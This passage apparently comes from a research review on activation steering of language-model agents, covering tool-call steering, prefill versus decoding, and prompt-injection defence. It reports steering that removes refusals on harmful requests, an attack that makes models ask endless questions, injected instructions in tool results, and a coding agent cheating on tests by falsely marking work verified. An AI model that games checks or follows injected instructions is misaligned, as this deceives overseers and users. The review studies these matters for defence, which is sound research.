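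The five models had access to a search engine, a calculator and Python. Without steering, they called a tool on 7% to 83% of questions. At a steering strength of −2, all five stopped calling tools. At strength 2, four called a tool on every question and Qwen3-4B did so on 82%. Steering largely preserved Qwen3-4B's choice of tool. At strength 2, it used the search engine for all its calls on factual questions and the calculator for 99% of its calls on arithmetic questions. Under strong steering, two other models also called tools that did not exist.

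More calls improved the answers when the model lacked the knowledge. On questions about obscure subjects, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 29% without searching to 56% with about 1.1 searches per question. But the direction doesn't fully determine whether the model makes a call. When Chen and colleagues set every question to the same value along it, Qwen3-4B made calls on only 16% of questions, even at a high value. Because they steered both phases together, the change at the last prompt token could account for most of these results.

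Esakkiraja and colleagues, whose probes predicted tool calls before any reasoning, also tested whether steering could change those calls. They used the difference of means between prompts with and without a call at the final prompt position, and added it during both prefill and decoding. For each model, benchmark and direction, they took 100 held-out examples and counted how often the action changed:

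| Model and benchmark | Steering strengths | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10%, 26%, 49% | 16%, 38%, 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 4, 8, 12 | 6%, 12%, 26% | 11%, 32%, 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10%, 9%, 11% | 3%, 13%, 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 10, 20, 30 | 9%, 27%, 58% | 29%, 52%, 79% |

The last row uses larger strengths because the activations there were much larger. Stronger steering changed more actions in every row except GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call, where suppression stayed at about 10% at all three strengths.

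As a control, they steered with a direction for true versus false statements from an unrelated reasoning test, which changed no actions in any model or benchmark. However, they describe this control as steering "during generation". If they did not also steer the prompt, the control does not show how the models would have reacted to an equally large disturbance while processing it.

Steering usually lengthened the reasoning. On When2Call, Qwen3-4B's average reasoning grew from 537 to 741 tokens when steering made it drop a tool call, and from 208 to 477 tokens when it kept the call despite the steering.

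In one example, the user asks the agent to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool is set_volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replies that it cannot play music. With steering at strength 12, it also writes that the tool only changes the volume, but then writes that the user wants the volume at 100 and calls set_volume with that value.

Two other language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the steered responses with the unsteered ones. They agreed on how to classify 58 of the calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B justified the call by inventing a fact, a default value or a user's wish. In the other 5, it recognized an obstacle but dismissed it for weak reasons. Long hedging was more common when steering suppressed a call. The judges knew the direction of steering, which may have influenced their classification.

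Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret the invented reasons as rationalizations of a decision already made. But they steered the reasoning tokens too, so the vector may have distorted the reasoning first, and that reasoning may then have led to the call. Giving an unsteered model the steered reasoning would show whether the text alone is enough to produce the call.

Suppressing a call can also make an agent defer more to the user. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the unsteered model searched for one. The steered model questioned whether the tool needed the state as well as the city, then asked the user for more information.

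### Choosing among tools

A vector that makes the price-list agent call a tool does not determine whether it searches the web or runs code. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the choice between tools in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. They computed a vector for each tool by averaging the residual stream at the last prompt token over two or three requests that should lead to that tool. To switch the model from one tool to another, they subtracted the first tool's vector from the second's and steered with the difference.

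They ended each prompt with the opening of a tool call, up to the quotation mark before the tool's name, so the model's next token started the name. In the main experiment, they made the edit once, at the last prompt token in the last layer, with strength 0.7.

The experiment tested all 210 pairs of a starting tool and a different target tool from a set of 15, each on a request that wasn't used to compute the tool vectors. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, the edit produced the target tool's full name in 56% to 78% of pairs. Without steering, the models named the target in at most 1% of pairs. Random vectors of the same length switched the tool in at most 3 of the 210 pairs.

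The upper end of this range is almost the highest possible score, because four of the tools have names that begin with "get". An edit in the last layer changes only the first token of the name, so it can start a name with "get" but cannot choose how the name continues. This rules out all 12 switches between two "get" tools. From each of the other 11 tools, the edit can switch to at most one "get" tool instead of four, which rules out another 33 switches. That leaves 165 of 210 pairs, or 79%. The three strongest models switched 161 to 163.

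The same limit is more severe with real tools. On ToolBench, a collection of APIs whose names begin with their subject area, the eight models produced the full target name in only 23% to 37% of pairs. Steering usually produced a name from the right subject area, but in the sampled pairs it never switched a model from one tool to another in the same area. It also failed to switch between tools with nearly synonymous names, such as send_email and send_message.

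Such an edit could work by raising the score of the target tool's name, without affecting how the model chooses a tool. Wu and colleagues tested this by steering with a direction built from the weights that convert the residual stream into scores for the tool names. In the last layer, this direction worked at least as well as the tool vectors. The 56% to 78% result is therefore little evidence of control over anything beyond the next token's score. An output filter that boosted the same token could have much the same effect.

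In the middle layers, the tool vectors worked better than the score-raising direction in all three models tested. Wu and colleagues also removed every part of the steering direction that would directly raise or lower the score of any of the 15 names. After this removal, 92% to 100% of the switches remained at the best middle layers, but at most 2 of 210 remained in the last layer. So part of the choice passes through the middle layers in a form that later layers turn into a name.

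When steering switched the tool, the model sometimes adapted the rest of the call to the new one. Gemma 3 4B searched for "Apple stock price" when a question about Apple's share price was redirected to a search engine, and it requested a song called "hello" when a request to translate "hello" into French was redirected to a music player. Supplying the new tool's name as text led to similar adaptations, so the rest of the call may simply follow from the name.

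The tool vectors also give warning of a wrong choice before the model writes the tool's name. Wu and colleagues compared a request with each tool vector and measured the gap between the two closest matches. Small gaps tended to precede wrong choices, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 in four models on BFCL. The model's confidence in its first token predicted errors less well in all four models, and the difference was clear in three. Each model made only 13 to 61 errors, too few to set a reliable threshold for raising an alarm.

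### Between prefill and decoding

An edit at the final prompt position counts as prefill-only steering, but like decode-only steering, it leaves the stored keys, values and recurrent states from all earlier prompt tokens unchanged. The success of such edits shows that an experimenter can change a tool call without changing those stored states. Yap's prefill-only steering covered the whole prompt, but some of its advantage over decode-only steering may have come from the last token alone.

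The same edit can count as prefill or decoding, depending on whether the tokens it acts on come from the prompt or the model. Wu and colleagues supplied the opening of the tool call, so the quotation mark was part of the prompt. In an ordinary agent, the model would generate that opening, and an edit at the quotation mark would be decode-only. Identical tokens produce essentially the same activations either way, so the edit should switch the tool about as often. Decode-only steering may therefore still change which tool an agent names, even if the agent opens the call with its first token. Wu and colleagues did not test steering over several agent turns.

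One experiment steered only generated tokens. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) told five transformers to begin every response with three hash signs followed by the name of an action, such as Reasoning, Code, Search or AskUser. Editing the activations at the hash signs can therefore influence which action the model names next.

They ran each model on complete example conversations and recorded the residual stream at the hash signs. The steering vector points from the average state before a tool's name to the average state before "Reasoning". Unlike Yap's vector, it therefore comes from the same kind of token at which the experimenters later applied it. They added it only when the model was about to choose an action, at strength 1, and used a different vector for each type of task. In mathematics problems it targeted Code,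 and in vague requests that lacked details it targeted AskUser. The average number of tool calls changed as follows:

| Model | Mathematics, unsteered | Mathematics, steered | Vague requests, unsteered | Vague requests, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.90 | 0.56 | 3.80 | 2.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.93 | 0.35 | 3.77 | 1.32 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 2.35 | 0.52 | 1.80 | 1.64 |
| Mistral-Small (24B) | 1.55 | 0.13 | 2.52 | 1.81 |
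| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.53 | 0.82 | 2.71 | 2.47 |

Adding the vector reduced tool calls on mathematics tasks by more than three quarters in every model and lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. On vague requests, the reduction in calls ranged from 65% in Llama-3.1-8B to 9% in the 70-billion-parameter version. Removing the residual stream's component along the vector increased calls in both types of task.

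The effect on deference was more complicated than the counts suggest. On vague requests, the agents recovered fewer of the missing details when steering reduced their calls, as one would expect, but also when the opposite intervention increased them. Both interventions seem to have made the conversations worse, regardless of their effect on the number of questions.

The vector's effect also depended on the response format, though this was tested only on Llama-3.1-8B with mathematics problems. The vector, built from responses that named actions after hash signs, still removed 63.9% of calls when the model named its actions in JSON. A vector built from JSON responses removed only 15.5% of calls when the model used hash signs.

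Chen and colleagues nevertheless show that decode-only steering can change how often a transformer calls tools, whereas Yap detected no effect in his hybrid model. The difference may be due to the architecture, the vector, or the format. Chen and colleagues' vector acted at the token just before the action's name, and their format guaranteed that the model would generate such a token after prefill.

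Models that reason before acting provide such a token without a special format. At the end of the prompt, they are about to write reasoning, so the tool-call marker is not yet a likely next token. In their study of call rates, Chen and colleagues therefore had to skip the reasoning in such models to read the decision from the marker's probability. When the model does reason, the token just before the marker is one it has generated, so an edit there would be decode-only. An experimenter could also steer any of the hundreds of tokens before it to influence the reasoning that leads to the call.

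In one comparison that fits this expectation, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B at strength 12 on When2Call and suppressed 49% of its calls when it reasoned and 18% when it did not. They induced calls in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. Reasoning gave the vector many more tokens to act on, but it may also have made the model less certain, and they applied the vector to the prompt in both conditions. None of these studies steered only the reasoning before a tool call and left the prompt unchanged.

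## Which tokens must be steered, and for how long

Many steering methods add a steering vector at every token the model generates. If steering a single token works nearly as well, most of these additions are unnecessary, and decode-only steering, which skips the prompt, may miss the position that matters most. Several experiments on transformers have varied which tokens receive the vector and for how long, but few involved agents.

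### One token or the whole response

Zhu and Zhu tested Prefix Steering, which starts at the final prompt position and stops after a set number of tokens. They applied it for one or five tokens in Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B. They compared it with "full steering", which starts at the same position but continues to the end of the response. Unlike Yap's all-positions steering, full steering leaves the earlier prompt tokens unchanged, so it differs from one-token Prefix Steering only by also steering the generated tokens.

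In three of the five tasks, the steering was meant to make the model refuse harmful requests, express positive sentiment or be polite. In the other two, it was meant to make the model end its solution to a mathematics problem with the answer in a box or in plain text. None of the tasks involved an agent or tools. Zhu and Zhu also measured how much capability the models kept, using exam questions for the first three tasks and the correctness of the mathematical answers for the other two.

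They built the vectors for the first three tasks from 100 examples with the behaviour and 100 without it. For the answer formats, they compared 50 problems with and without a format instruction. They then used 50 more examples to choose the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's capability.

Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control that full steering gave, while preserving more capability. In OLMo 3 7B, steering for longer made the model refuse harmful requests somewhat more often but reduced its accuracy on exam questions more. Full steering also gave the strongest control in some other comparisons, so steering the generated tokens did have an effect.

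The search for the best strength may have put full steering at a disadvantage. Zhu and Zhu tried only four strengths, at 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of the residual stream. If 0.1 is too weak for full steering and 1 damages the output, the best strength is somewhere between the two, where they didn't search. However, short interventions also did well with a second method, which rotates the residual stream to a chosen angle from the steering direction, so the coarse search is unlikely to explain the whole result.

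The two answer-format tasks are the most informative about timing, because the steered behaviour appears only at the end of a solution that can run to 4,096 tokens. Brief steering still changed the format. It worked better than a written instruction for plain-text answers, but the instruction worked well for boxed ones. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models may already tend to box mathematical answers, so only the plain format requires overriding their default.

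### Strength that varies during decoding

Instead of stopping abruptly, an experimenter can reduce the strength gradually. Zhu and Zhu tested two such schedules on OLMo 3 7B. One lowers the strength in a straight line to zero, and the other shrinks it exponentially:

c(t) = c₀ exp(−t/128)

Here c₀ is the initial strength and t is the number of tokens after the final prompt position. After 128 tokens, 37% of the initial strength remains, and after 512 tokens about 2%.

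They also tested Dynamic Activation Composition, which sets the strength at each step according to how much steering would change the next token. It runs the model once without steering and once at a maximum strength, here 2, and compares the two sets of probabilities:

c(t) = min(D, 2)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the unsteered probabilities p from the steered probabilities s. It is the sum of p ln(p/s) over the most likely tokens, and it is zero when p and s are identical.

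Suppose the price-list agent is about to name a tool, and the unsteered probabilities are 70% for ask_user, 20% for web_search and 10% for code_execute. If steering at full strength would change them to 20%, 50% and 30%, D is about 0.58, and the method steers at a strength of about 0.58. In the middle of a word, steering usually changes the probabilities little, so D is close to zero and the method barely steers. It can therefore concentrate its steering on the tokens where the agent makes a choice, even if they come late in the response.

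The method steers too weakly when the agent has a strong preference. If the agent would choose ask_user with 99% probability and full-strength steering would lower this only to 90%, D is about 0.07. The method then barely steers, although this agent needs stronger steering than the first one.

A third policy, Adaptive Activation Steering, uses a probe to set the steering strength. The strength is 12(1 − p), where p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the desired property is already present. This gives a strength of 9 when p is 25% and 1.2 when p is 90%.

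Across the five tasks, these policies gave more control than short Prefix Steering in several settings, but none consistently improved both control and capability. Steering five tokens gave stronger control than steering one, but reduced capability somewhat. *Steer Like the LLM* takes a related approach and trains a model to estimate a separate strength for each token position, so that the steering imitates the internal effect of a written prompt.

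### Vectors and cache edits confined to the prompt

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained vectors for use on prompt tokens. The task was to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into an answer while following the user's instruction. For each concept, they trained the vector and its strength together on 72 example responses, so they didn't have to search for a suitable strength afterwards.

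They compared different positions on ten concepts per model, with a separately trained vector for each choice of positions. A language model scored the responses from 0 to 2 for how well they expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The best overall scores were:

| Tokens steered | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
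| Whole prompt | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| First four prompt tokens | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Last four prompt tokens | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1.08 |
| First two and last two prompt tokens | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

Steering the whole prompt made all three models express the concept most strongly, even more than steering both the prompt and the response. But it lowered answer quality so much that its overall score was the worst or nearly the worst. Prompt-only steering can therefore be too strong or too weak, depending on how many tokens it covers.

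The prompts in this comparison averaged only 13 to 21 tokens, so four tokens made up a fifth to a third of the text. With prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the smaller models responded less to the prompt-only vectors. On grade-school mathematics problems, Bao and colleagues compared four-token steering with steering throughout, using the better of their two training objectives:

| Model | Steering score, prompt only | Steering score, throughout | Correct answers, unsteered | Correct answers, prompt only | Correct answers, throughout |
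|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 | 0.70 | 79.0% | 50.3% | 5.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.58 | 0.75 | 93.0% | 66.8% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.08 | 0.90 | 97.0% | 79.2% | 6.9% |

Steering throughout left the models almost unable to solve the problems. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when a model has to bring an unrelated concept into a calculation, but a written instruction to do so lowered Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy only to 93.4%. The instruction also had the highest steering score in all three models.

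When users told the model to suppress the concept, steering throughout was the most robust. This may matter for agents, whose prompts often contain explicit rules about when to ask or act. A brief intervention that works on a neutral prompt may fail when the prompt contains such a rule.

Bao and colleagues also found that steering throughout and steering only the prompt work by different mechanisms and have different optimal vector directions, so a vector made for one cannot simply be used for the other. This adds to the doubt about whether Yap's prompt-derived vector suited generated tokens.

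Steering can also be done by editing the KV cache after prefill. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* describes adding one vector to the stored key and another to the stored value at one prompt position, in every layer. The vectors come from prompts whose worked examples either include reasoning steps or give only the answer. The model has already computed the last prompt token's output before the edit, so the method appends a neutral token, such as a line break. The model processes this token with the edited cache, so the edit can influence even the first generated token.

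The paper argues that ordinary steering can become too strong because its effects build up from one token to the next, whereas a cache edit happens once. The edit's effects can still spread, because every later token reads the edited cache and stores its own keys and values. In tests of six small models on four reasoning benchmarks, the cache edit scored higher than ordinary activation steering in 19 of 24 comparisons and higher than no steering in 20. Many differences were small. Llama-3.2-3B improved from 74.3% to 79.3% on science questions but fell from 68.5% to 67.2% on grade-school mathematics.

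*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes scaling the stored keys of an instruction's tokens. Multiplying a key by 1.2 multiplies its match score with every query by 1.2, so a head that already attends to the instruction attends to it more. The stored values don't change, so the instruction's content stays the same.

### Steering only what the tools return

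An agent receives new prompt text on every turn, so prefill-only steering can act repeatedly during a run. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) used this to defend agents against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other document that the agent retrieves, to make it do something its user never authorized.

CounterSteer derives a steering direction by comparing activations from episodes in which a model followed an embedded instruction with activations from episodes in which it resisted. During prefill, it subtracts this direction from the residual stream for every token of every tool result, at three layers in each model, then rescales the residual stream to its original norm. It does not steer the system prompt, the user's message or the generated tokens. The software only needs the start and end positions of each tool result.

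Russinovich tested five transformers on 180 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that face injected instructions while working on ordinary tasks:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, steered | Ordinary tasks completed, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
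| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

(The figure of 94.4% for gpt-oss-20b ignores differences in the kind of dash and space characters it wrote. Without that allowance it is 85.2%.)

The defence, which steers only part of the prompt, also held up fairly well when an attacker rewrote the injected text up to six times in response to the agent's behaviour. It cut the attack's success rate from 67.3% to 17.5% in gpt-oss-20b and from 73.0% to 18.8% in Qwen3-30B.

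Steering made the models worse at some tasks that required reasoning about the retrieved text. When Russinovich placed benchmark questions inside a steered tool result, gpt-oss-20b's multiple-choice accuracy fell by 10.8 percentage points and its instruction-following score by 15.2. Much of the general decline in performance seems to come from any disturbance of this size, since steering in two random directions at matching strength reduced completion of ordinary AgentDojo tasks even more.

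CounterSteer was much better at preventing calls to the attacker's chosen tool than at preventing changes to the arguments of a legitimate call. An attacker who tried different wordings got the agent to call the wrong tool in 3 of 18 cases, but to use a manipulated argument in 13 of 18. A manipulated argument might make the agent send the right email to the wrong address.

Russinovich traces this weakness to when the model decides. Probes on the injected text and at the end of the prompt predicted a manipulated argument no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.45 to 0.53. Probes at the point where the model wrote the argument reached 0.82 to 0.90. Typically, the model first quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning, then adopted it and wrote the manipulated value about 1,300 characters into its response. By then, the instruction was also in tokens the model had generated, which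 CounterSteer does not edit.

The late reading needs caution, because a probe just before the argument may detect the value the model is about to write, as Han and colleagues' probes detected the next candidate in a puzzle. The early probes' failure is still notable because Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict well from the final prompt position whether a model would call a tool. Whether to call a tool may therefore be determined during prefill, and the contents of the call much later.

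If the decision comes late, steering during decoding should help. Russinovich tested this with a direction taken from the point where the model writes the argument, at the highest strength that did not stop the agent from acting. Attacks succeeded in 4 of 65 cases with this steering and 5 of 65 without it. This type of attack usually succeeds against undefended models, so the low rates suggest that the prefill edit was active in both conditions. If so, the decoding steering could have prevented at most five attacks.

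Steering in both phases left 11 of 18 cases vulnerable to an attacker who searched for effective wordings, compared with 13 for the prefill edit alone. This difference could easily be chance. The experiment therefore found no benefit from adding decode steering to an effective prefill defence, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one.

### Altered memory or altered text

Zhu and Zhu do not establish whether the effects of their brief interventions lasted through altered memory or through altered text. In their refusal example, they steered only the final prompt position, and the model began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse. Having written that one word may have been enough to make the model continue with a refusal. For the answer formats, the model may have stated the format early in its solution and kept to it, or it may have retained the change only in memory.

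Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, came closer to separating the two. They steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, away from refusal on 100 harmful requests, all of which it refused without steering. They applied the vector at one layer to all token positions and varied what happened to the reasoning:

| Reasoning | Steering | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
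| Original | None | 0% |
| Original | On | 39% |
| Removed | On | 70% |
| Written anew under steering | On | 94% |
| Written under steering, then reused | Off | 48% |

(These steered runs use a vector taken from the end of the instruction. Another vector, taken from the end of the reasoning, led the model to answer 43% of requests when it kept its original reasoning.)

In the last row, an unsteered model read reasoning that a steered model had written and answered 48 of 100 requests that it had previously refused. No altered activations carried over, so the text alone must have caused the change. In the second row, the original reasoning had the opposite effect, limiting the success rate to 39% even though steering affected every position.

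The text does not explain the whole effect, because the model answered another 46% of requests when steering stayed on. This increase could come from changes to the model's memory of the prompt and reasoning, or from steering the answer directly as the model wrote it. The published conditions do not separate these two causes, because none keeps the steered model's memory while turning steering off just before the answer.

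The 70% in the third row is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues conclude that the original reasoning counteracts the steering, but removing the reasoning may weaken refusal by itself, and the table has no unsteered condition without reasoning for comparison. The percentages are also approximate, since the automatic classifier agreed with human judges on 86% of the 50 responses checked. The results come from one model, and the steered percentages are for the layer that worked best.

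The stored keys and values of steered tokens can make longer conversations less coherent from turn to turn. *Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this KV-cache contamination. As an alternative, it derives the steering from what a system prompt contributes to attention.

This problem occurs only if the server keeps its stored results between turns. An agent that becomes incoherent after ten steered turns on such a server may therefore behave better on one that discards them, even with the same vector and strength.

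### Self-correction while steering continues

Text already in the context can also work against an intervention that is still active. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five transformers to explain everyday and mathematical topics while steering them towards something unrelated. They describe adding the steering vector to every generated token. For each vector, they chose a strength at which the first attempt would score about 30 out of 100 for relevance, compared with an average of about 91 for unsteered answers.

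Llama-3.3-70B sometimes tried to correct its off-topic text while being steered. In one example, it was steered towards body positions and asked how to calculate probabilities. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. The second attempt was much better but included an irrelevant reference to optics.

Such explicit restarts occurred in 7.4% of its 4,877 steered responses. In 3.8% of all responses, the last attempt was better than the first. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, had success rates below 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 responses. The true rate of recovery may be higher, because the count leaves out models that return to the topic without saying so.

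McKenzie and colleagues used a prefilling control to test whether the restart depended on detecting the steering itself. They had an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B continue the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic responses as if it had written them. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and its answer improved in about 95% of those. Under steering, the model restarted in 2% to 3% of comparable cases, and its answer improved in about half of those restarts. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction, and continued steering makes corrections rarer and less successful.

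To examine what happened after a restart, the researchers compared three kinds of continuation from 447 episodes, all under steering. The average relevance score was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 after an equally long passage of the model's own corrected text. Relevant text in the context therefore helped the model stay on topic despite the steering. The corrected text may have helped more because of its wording or because self-correction engages another mechanism in the model.

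Prompting Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%. Agent scaffolds often contain similar advice, such as to check the plan before acting. If a developer steers such an agent away from asking questions, the agent might start to run code, reread its own reasoning and decide to ask after all. But McKenzie and colleagues did not test agents, and an agent might not recognize acting without asking as a mistake the way Llama-3.3-70B recognized an irrelevant topic.

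### Early and late steering

The evidence for early steering is strong in transformers. Changing one to five tokens can alter the style, format or safety of a whole response, and changing only the tool results can stop an agent from following an attacker's instructions. Continuing to steer usually adds some control but increasingly degrades the output. Similarly, in Yap's hybrid model, steering the generated tokens as well as the prompt affected tool use more than steering the prompt alone.

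Late steering is less well tested than early steering, but it can clearly change what transformers do. If McKenzie and colleagues left the prompt unsteered, as their description suggests, then steering only the generated tokens was enough to pull five models far off the topic of the user's question. Cox and colleagues reversed yes-or-no answers with decode-only steering, and Chen and colleagues changed how often models called tools.

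Late steering has to counteract more text. At the final prompt position, the model has written nothing yet, so a small change can determine how the response begins. A few hundred tokens later, the model's reasoning may already favour one action, and a vector has to overcome that reasoning as well as the prompt. This disadvantage should be smaller if the earlier text hasn't addressed the choice being steered, such as an argument the model fills in at the end of a long response.

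None of these transformer studies compares decode-only with prefill-only steering using the same model, task and vector. Russinovich comes closest, but he used different directions in the two phases and seems to have left the prefill edit on. Zhu and Zhu could have made the comparison by adding one condition in which steering starts at the first generated token instead of the final prompt position. Without this comparison, we cannot tell from transformer experiments whether the large gap Yap found between the two modes is specific to his hybrid model.

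## Experiments on asking, staying authorized, abstaining and refusing

Most steering experiments so far changed whether a model called a tool, which is different from whether it deferred to its user. An agent can hold back in four ways that are easy to confuse. The price-list agent asks when it checks with the user which day's rate to use. It stays authorized when it converts the prices without also emailing the new list to customers. It abstains when it has no search tool and replies that it does not know today's rate. It refuses when it declines to make the list because the user wants it for a forged invoice.

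Only asking and staying authorized count as deference, because they leave a decision to the user. An agent abstains because it lacks information, and an agent that refuses puts its own judgement above the user's wishes, which is closer to the opposite of deference. But researchers have steered refusal and abstention far more often than asking or staying authorized, so much of the evidence on deference is indirect.

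### Steering a model to ask

In *Asking Forever*, Coalson, Fang and Hong (2026) studied an attack that raises an operator's costs by prolonging conversations. They steered four chat models with 3 to 22 billion parameters to ask clarifying questions. They trained one vector per layer on synthetic dialogues in which the assistant keeps asking questions instead of answering, and added the vectors at the last token of the user's message. Another model played the user and ended the conversation once it judged the original request fully answered.

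On grade-school mathematics problems, the unsteered models needed one reply, while the steered models took 8.6 to 9.8 on average, even though the simulated user cooperated. These problems contain all the information required to solve them, so nearly all of the extra questions were unnecessary. A system message had almost the same effect as steering on Mistral-22B (9.6 replies) but very little effect on Qwen2.5-3B (1.5 replies).

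The experiment shows that a vector can make a model ask questions whether or not there is anything to ask. The same kind of vector might make the price-list agent ask for the date, then the number of decimal places, then the purpose of the list.

A good question also has to lead somewhere. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, tested whether steering helps an agent choose between calling a tool, asking for missing information and abstaining when no tool is suitable. They also measured whether the agent succeeded on the follow-up. On Qwen3-8B, the results for a steering vector from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most, were as follows:

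| Method | First decision | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 42.00% | 16.25% |
| Prompting | 40.50% | 24.50% |

The gap on the follow-up is larger than the small lead on the first decision. On all three models, prompting also had higher follow-up success than every reported steering method. An agent that correctly asks for the date may still fail to use the user's answer, and a test that ends at the question would miss this failure.

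### Steering a sense of authorization

Russinovich's defence against injected instructions helps an agent keep to what its user authorized, but the direction used in the defence represents following an embedded instruction, not having permission. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) proposes steering agents in a team towards their assigned roles, so that they don't take over each other's work.

*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a direction for authorization itself. It reports one independent researcher's experiments on one small model, and the site's automated moderation rejected it under a rule against text written with language models. Its results are therefore tentative until others check them.

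The model was Gemma-2-2B as released. It played a coding assistant making its eighth and last attempt to pass a test, under threat of shutdown. It could try to solve the problem or take a forbidden shortcut, such as setting a variable that marks the solution as verified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each response was cheating.

The author built the authorization vector from 100 pairs of stories about an agent acting with or without authorization. Its strength is a fraction of the residual stream's typical length. For two of the shortcuts, the author tested prompts with three framings, and the model cheated at these rates:

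| Shortcut and framing | Strength −0.10 | Unsteered | Strength +0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report to a server, authorized | 20% | 65% | 72% |
| False report to a server, ambiguous | 59% | 75% | 88% |
| False report to a server, unauthorized | 31% | 42% | 69% |
| Copied solution, authorized | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| Copied solution, ambiguous | 12% | 4% | 7% |
| Copied solution, unauthorized | 14% | 19% | 28% |

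In seven of the post's ten comparisons, the rate was 14 to 52 percentage points higher at +0.10 than at −0.10. The rate did not change for a fourth shortcut, inserting a false entry into a database.

The unauthorized framing matters most for deference, and there negative steering lowered cheating by 11 and 5 points from the unsteered rates. With 100 runs per setting, the margins of error on these drops are about 13 and 10 points, so both could be chance. The largest drop, from 65% to 20%, came under the authorized framing, where taking the shortcut is least clearly a breach. The increase from 42% to 69% under the unauthorized framing is much less likely to be chance. These results are therefore better evidence that steering can make a model overstep than that it can keep a model within bounds.

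Emotion steering also changed how often the model cheated. When the shortcut was the variable, the model cheated in 26% of unsteered runs. Steering towards "calm and confident" raised this to 44%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 4%. But when the shortcut was copying a stored solution, steering in either direction reduced cheating, from 46% to 8% and 0%. A developer therefore could not assume that steering towards calm would consistently raise or lower cheating.

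### A null result that timing cannot explain

The author also trained probes to predict cheating from activations during the model's responses, then subtracted the probes' directions from the residual stream. For one probe, the post reports results for three conditions, each rated by two judge models. Five of the six results were within 10 percentage points of zero. The sixth was a 30-point drop that appeared in only one judge's ratings.

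The author subtracted the direction at every token of the prompt and the response, so this null result, unlike Yap's decode-only result, cannot be due to the intervention starting too late to affect the decision.

The probe's direction may have tracked cheating without helping to cause it. The choice of layer may also explain the result, since the author subtracted the direction at layer 20, whereas the emotion and authorization vectors acted at layer 17. The experiment may also have missed a real effect, because each comparison had a margin of error of 20 to 25 points. Five of the seven reductions from baseline that the post attributes to the authorization vector were smaller than that.

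The post attributes the contrast to addition working and subtraction failing as interventions. This explanation is unconvincing, because steering at a negative strength is also subtraction. The two kinds of direction also came from different sources, one from stories and the other from a classifier trained on the model's own responses.

Another weakness is that the ratings are uncertain. On the same unsteered responses, one judge found cheating in 80% and the other in 33%, so a change of 10 points means little.

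The post also shows that probes that seem to detect a decision early can be misleading. Probes at the final prompt position predicted cheating with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 when trained and tested on the same conditions, but fell to chance (0.49 to 0.52) on conditions left out of training. They had probably learned to recognize conditions with high rates of cheating. The author infers that the model decides during generation, but it could also decide earlier and represent the decision differently in each condition, which such a probe would miss.

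### Three directions for abstention

Abstention overlaps with asking because a model that lacks information can either say so or ask for it. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compared three reasons to abstain: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a harmful request. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B and computed a difference-of-means vector for each reason from 64 pairs of questions.

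The two questions in a pair shared a template. In an ambiguity pair, one question might ask when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out, and the other might leave out the year, so that it could refer to more than one film. For missing-knowledge pairs, the researchers replaced a real name with an invented one. Vectors from these pairs changed abstention more than vectors from unrelated collections of questions, which differ in many ways besides the reason to abstain.

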